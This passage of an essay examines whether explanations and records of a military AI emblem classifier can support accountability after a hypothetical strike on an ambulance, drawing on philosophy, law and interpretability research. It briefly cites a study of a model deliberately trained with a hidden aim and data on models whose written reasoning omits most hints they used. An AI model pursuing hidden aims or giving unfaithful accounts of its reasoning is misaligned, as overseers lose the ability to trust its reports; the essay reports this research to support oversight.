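In the other missions, a camp's security system uses SHAP to show that an object's speed and direction made it look like a threat, and a chat assistant advises an operator on which vehicles are lawful targets. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want users to understand how a result came about, which they count as part of traceability. But they accept that explanation methods can provide this understanding "only to a certain level", that systems with several layers are highly challenging to explain, and that large language models lack interpretability. They conclude that explanations can support the user substantially, which is reasonable for an officer who can check the picture, but they offer no evidence that the explanations could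 serve as a record of the network's reasons.

### What could go on file

An explanation can be evidence if someone can state its error rate or repeat the experiment behind it. By that standard, Defence could file rather little today:

| Record | Could be evidence of | Known error | Only a lead on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal values | What the network calculated | Rounding differences on other hardware | What the values mean |
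| Concept scores | The step from the concepts to the output | The team can measure it for each concept on test images | Why a concept scored as it did |
| Heat map | Nothing by itself | No agreed measure | Which parts of the image to test |
| Attribution graph | Nothing by itself | A satisfying account for about one prompt in four | Which internal steps to test |
| English description of internal values | Nothing by itself | Frequent false details | Themes to investigate |
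| Written reasoning | What the model wrote | In the 2025 tests, it left out 61% to 75% of the hints used | Why the model gave its answer |

An experiment on the original model can turn a lead into evidence. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden aim, which showed up in several ways, including an extra verse added to poems. When they suppressed the features they thought were responsible, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. An inquiry could use a result like that because another laboratory with the same model and features could repeat it, and because the remaining 12% gives some idea of how much the explanation leaves out.

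In the ambulance case, the investigator could attach a heat map to the file to explain why they tested the dust and the roof, and report the scores from those tests as the finding. With a concept-based classifier, the investigator could also record that the network detected the red but not the cross, and how often its shape score is wrong in low sun.

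## Is a record enough if nobody can say why the system acted?

Suppose the missed ambulance has worse consequences. Defence knows that the enemy moves ammunition along the road in trucks. A commander sees the operator's report of a truck, sees no emblem warning, and orders a strike that kills two medics and their patient. Defence has a good responsibility record, development record and event log, and can replay the frame, but it can't fully explain the score of 0.31.

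Devitt and colleagues would tolerate some of this gap because aspects of human decisions can be inscrutable too. They give the comparison only one sentence, but philosophers have argued about it at much greater length.

### A double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people expect too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but can't describe the brain processes behind it, and those reasons may be rationalisations. People normally explain one another's actions through beliefs and aims. "Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation even though it doesn't mention neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's explanation should be at a similar level, for example by listing how much each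 factor counted.

There is fairly strong evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons for a choice. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

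Devitt and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Several of the crew remembered identifying the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and some remembered a military transponder signal, but the ship's computer had recorded a civilian one. An operator who remembers checking the ambulance's roof could be just as mistaken.

According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

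The argument gives Defence less latitude than it might seem to. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard of transparency to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. When the stakes are high, they want performance to be monitored regularly, and one of their examples is an official who can deploy armed forces. A system that informs air strikes is therefore unlikely to qualify for a lenient standard.

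Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that explanations in terms of beliefs are sometimes useless. An engineer needs to know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and wouldn't learn this from being told that the software "believed" the aircraft's nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. They add that people bear more responsibility for an algorithm than for a brain because they choose how to design it. This argument suits MCAS, because people wrote its rules. It also shows why an account of a neural network's design would be valuable, but the emblem classifier's whole design is on file and its score is still unexplained.

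Peters points out that giving a reason is partly a commitment. An operator who says "I report a vehicle as a truck only after checking the roof" will often try harder to check roofs afterwards, and colleagues can rely on that to some extent. An explanation attached to a network's output doesn't commit the network to anything. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent.

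Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but thinks human opacity is safer. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals. This seems the most important reply for Defence. An operator may overlook a dusty cross, but is unlikely to overlook a clean one, as a network might, because no tent is beside it. Armed forces can plan for familiar human errors with shorter shifts or a second observer. Freezing a network keeps its errors the same but doesn't make them familiar enough to plan for in this way.

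An inquiry can also ask the operator what they noticed and what anyone had told them about the classifier, and Defence can retrain or discipline the operator. Investigators can't replay the operator's decision, but they can run the network on thousands of altered frames, and fatigue or defensiveness won't affect the results. Punishing the network would serve no purpose, though, and if twenty aircraft carry version 3, all twenty will have the same weakness.

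Zerilli and colleagues don't think it matters that a machine can't be punished, because punishment exists to correct bad motives and machines have none. That is a fair point about the classifier, but the contractor wants a sale and an officer may want the system in service by a deadline, so Defence needs records of their choices too.

### Recording the choices or simplifying the model

Those choices are central to computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), which treats traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. The records have to show how a system worked, how people built it and what they built it for, in enough detail to explain why it behaves as it does. They connect what the system did mechanically to the goals of the people governing it.

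For example, the network produced the score of 0.31, but a person set the classifier's threshold at 0.5. At 0.3, the same frame would have triggered a warning. Suppose trials had produced 4 false warnings an hour at 0.5 and 40 at 0.3, and the team chose 0.5 because it feared that operators would start to ignore the warnings. A note of that reasoning would explain an important part of why no warning appeared, and the team could write it without interpreting the network's weights. People also decided that 30 images of dusty emblems in low sun were enough and accepted a 20% miss rate.

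A file can contain all the right links and still lack this reasoning. The international standard for software life cycles defines traceability as how well someone can establish relationships between things such as requirements and tests. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that a traced record does not establish whether the linked decisions were justified. The classifier's file might link the threshold to a trial, a signature and a date without showing that anyone had considered 0.3. Defence should therefore ask for the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

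Cynthia Rudin, also a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, instead of trying to explain black-box models. In the passage that Peters quotes, Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a model completely would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation can therefore be wrong for some inputs. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

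Accuracy is the main point of disagreement. A House of Lords committee proposed that regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and law, even if it is less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep neural networks out of the fields that would gain most from them. Suppose an ordinary emblem classifier misses 4% of ambulances and an interpretable one misses 6%. The interpretable one would miss 20 more ambulances in every thousand, and explaining those errors afterwards would not undo any harm to the crews.

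However, Rudin suggests a milder rule than the committee's. It would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so the objection about accuracy doesn't apply. Networks that had to use named concepts lost about two percentage points of accuracy on birds and nothing on knee X-rays, so nobody can say in advance whether an interpretable emblem classifier would perform equally well. Defence could require the contractor to build both kinds and compare them on the same images before it accepts the opaque one. Gaetjens and colleagues similarly advise developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm isn't necessarily the one that best helps a decision-maker.

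### What an explanation has to contain

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined when society and American law demand explanations from people. They found that people usually have to explain a decision when it affected someone else, there is something to gain from knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. A gambler who wins at roulette owes the casino no explanation, because the casino has no recourse and nothing to learn. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify demanding an explanation on weaker evidence of error. The strike on the ambulance clearly meets all three conditions.

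Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. It should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases turn out differently, or two different cases turn out the same?

This account suits neural networks fairly well, because nobody has to interpret the weights to answer the questions. Replay showed that removing the dust and changing the light together would have produced a warning, which answers the question about changing a factor and gives some idea of the main factors. Comparing similar cases is harder, because the network found 16 of 20 dusty emblems in low sun during testing, and nobody knows what set this one apart from those 16.

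Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind should generally be technically feasible, though sometimes onerous, and that for now AI should meet a similar standard to people. Their examples mostly involve factors that already have names, such as a loan applicant's income. The emblem classifier receives 120,000 numbers, none of which represents dust by itself, so an investigator has to think of dust as a possible cause and then find a realistic way to remove it from the picture.

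### Four uses of the ambulance file

To assign responsibility, an inquiry mainly needs the responsibility record, the event log and the test results from the development record. It can use these to establish who accepted the 20% miss rate, whether anyone told the commander about it, and what the operator could see. The officer who accepted the rate accepted misses from any cause, so being unable to explain a particular miss doesn't excuse that officer.

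The reason could matter for the contractor, whose annotators had wrongly labelled 6 of the 30 dusty emblems "no emblem". To find out whether this caused the miss, the team could retrain the network 20 times with the wrong labels and 20 times with correct ones, using new random starting values each time. Suppose the networks miss the ambulance in 11 of the 20 runs with wrong labels and 3 of the 20 with correct ones, which is 55% and 15%. If those rates are accurate, the chance that correct labels would have prevented a miss is at least

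$$\frac{0.55 - 0.15}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

A civil court normally asks whether the harm would more probably than not have been avoided, so this would be useful evidence against the contractor. But 20 runs is a small sample, and courts are wary of deciding what caused a single event from statistics alone.

The development record and replay give engineers much of what they need to fix the fault. The same day, they could lower the threshold or restrict the classifier to times when the sun is at least 25 degrees above the horizon instead of 15. Later they could correct the labels, add dusty images and test again. Not knowing why the system acted matters if they are treating the wrong cause. If the network relies partly on tents to recognise ambulances, new images of dusty ambulances at field hospitals, where tents are common, might improve the test results without helping it recognise an ambulance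 alone on a road. Heat maps and similar methods are most useful when engineers are looking for the cause of a fault, because a wrong lead results only in a failed experiment.

Whether the precautions were lawful depends on what people knew before the strike. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't protected. When Australia joined Additional Protocol I, it declared its understanding that commanders have to decide on the information available to them at the time. An inquiry would therefore check the event log for what the commander saw and asked, and the development and responsibility records for what Defence knew about the classifier and whom it had told. The commander could not have known why the network scored the frame 0.31, so the reason would rarely affect the inquiry's judgement. The reason matters more at the next strike,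 because by then Defence knows that the classifier can fail in ways it doesn't fully understand, and needs a better justification for treating the lack of a warning as evidence.

The victims' families can't use Australian administrative law to demand reasons for the strike, but they can be compensated without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that under strict liability, an injured person has to prove only that the defendant caused the injury. Under its Tactical Payment Scheme, Defence can also pay people harmed by its overseas operations without admitting liability.

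The families would probably also want to know what happened, who is answerable and whether it could happen again. Defence could answer these questions fairly well from the four records other than the explanation. It could tell them that dust and low sun had obscured the cross, that it knew its detector missed one such emblem in five but nobody had told the commander, and that it has since restricted the detector's use. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, argues for keeping the human standard of explanation when public agencies make decisions with AI, because the agency then stays fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language. That seems right for the families as well. Defence still couldn't tell them why the network found 16 similar crosses and missed this one. But if the medics had died because an operator's attention lapsed for a few seconds,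 their families might have got no better answer.

### Blame for the operator

The event log records the operator's actions in detail, down to the second at which they labelled the vehicle a truck, but it records little more than a score for the network. Readers of such a log may blame the operator because they can see what the operator did wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's 2019 article relies on case studies, including the loss of Air France Flight 447, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

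The Uber crash in Tempe is a partial example. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide the next year, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television show, so she was at fault whatever the software did. Investigators also had excellent records of the software's mistakes, so a lack of evidence about the machine doesn't explain the outcome. The case suggests that good records of a design fault don't guarantee that the designers will be blamed.

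The Vincennes case shows that an accurate log can still give an unfair picture. Someone comparing only the computer's readings with the crew's reports would probably conclude that the crew were careless. Devitt and colleagues point out that speedboats were attacking the ship at the time, and that the commanding officer's belief in a coordinated attack was plausible. Defence could reduce the risk of unfair judgements by attaching the relevant test results to each operational log. A reader who sees that the operator reported a truck would then also see that the classifier misses 20% of emblems in those conditions.

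### Explanations that people trust too much

Evidence of misplaced trust comes from experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), who gave people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

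Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This complicates Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model may help engineers find faults but make a busy operator less likely to notice them. The participants weren't trained military operators, so the size of the effect in a command post is unknown. Devitt and colleagues cite research on operators with a similar result, in which some transparency improves their awareness and reduces their workload, but too much can make them perform worse.

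Peters suggests that people may also misplace their trust because they are used to reasons that commit the speaker to something, and so treat a machine's explanation as a commitment too. An operator who reads "no emblem: roof uniform in colour" may assume that the classifier will always check the roof. Defence might do better to show operators the miss rate for the current conditions and give detailed explanations to investigators, who have time to test them.

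### Who should choose the records?

A project with a limited budget can't record everything. Suppose the emblem classifier's contractor can afford only one of three additions: long-term storage of the video, a camera that tracks the operator's eyes, or a classifier with named concepts. The stored video would help the victims' families most, and the named concepts would help the engineers. The eye tracker could provide evidence for or against the operator, but none about the contractor. Engineers can estimate the cost of each, but cost alone can't determine whose questions Defence should be able to answer.

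Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, make this point about defence AI in general. They list five choices that involve trade-offs between values: how to divide up a system's life cycle, whom to involve, what accountability is meant to achieve, how to audit, and which mechanisms to use for transparency and traceability. For example, audits before deployment help to keep a system in line with ethical principles, while reports on its effects afterwards do more for openness and public trust. They also warn that relying only on numerical measures is likely to produce superficial compliance. By that standard, a contractor's report that it logged 99.9% of frames is weak evidence of compliance.

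Blanchard and colleagues, whose research the UK Ministry of Defence funded, criticise MEAID for not showing how to derive ethical requirements from its five facets. They think its guidance is not specific enough for accountable decision-makers. They also fault American guidance for leaving ethical decisions to individual developers and operators who may lack the expertise. If Defence doesn't decide which records to keep, a contractor's software team probably will.

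Under MEAID, the organisations that certify or acquire a system decide how much explanation is required. They have the technical knowledge and security clearances, but one that bought a system may not want a record showing it chose badly. Suppliers also have reasons to withhold information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) concerns opacity that people create deliberately and excuse by citing trade secrets or a fear that others will game the system. The comparison with inscrutable human minds doesn't excuse that kind of opacity, because the supplier could provide the information.

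Blanchard and colleagues think the organisation should choose after consulting the people affected, although they accept that wide consultation is slow and that secrecy limits it in defence. The Accountable Officer could propose what to record, and operators, accident investigators and military lawyers could comment. For a system that looks for protected emblems, Defence could also ask the International Committee of the Red Cross, which took part in the Canberra workshop. Someone outside the project should then approve the list, perhaps with advice from the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who works outside the normal chain of command.

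Much of the record would have to stay secret. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a defence organisation can still publish its criteria for deciding what to withhold. For instance, Defence could announce that it measures the classifier's miss rate separately for low sun and dust, and that it keeps the video of every flight for a stated number of years. It could also say that it withholds the miss rates because an enemy could exploit them.
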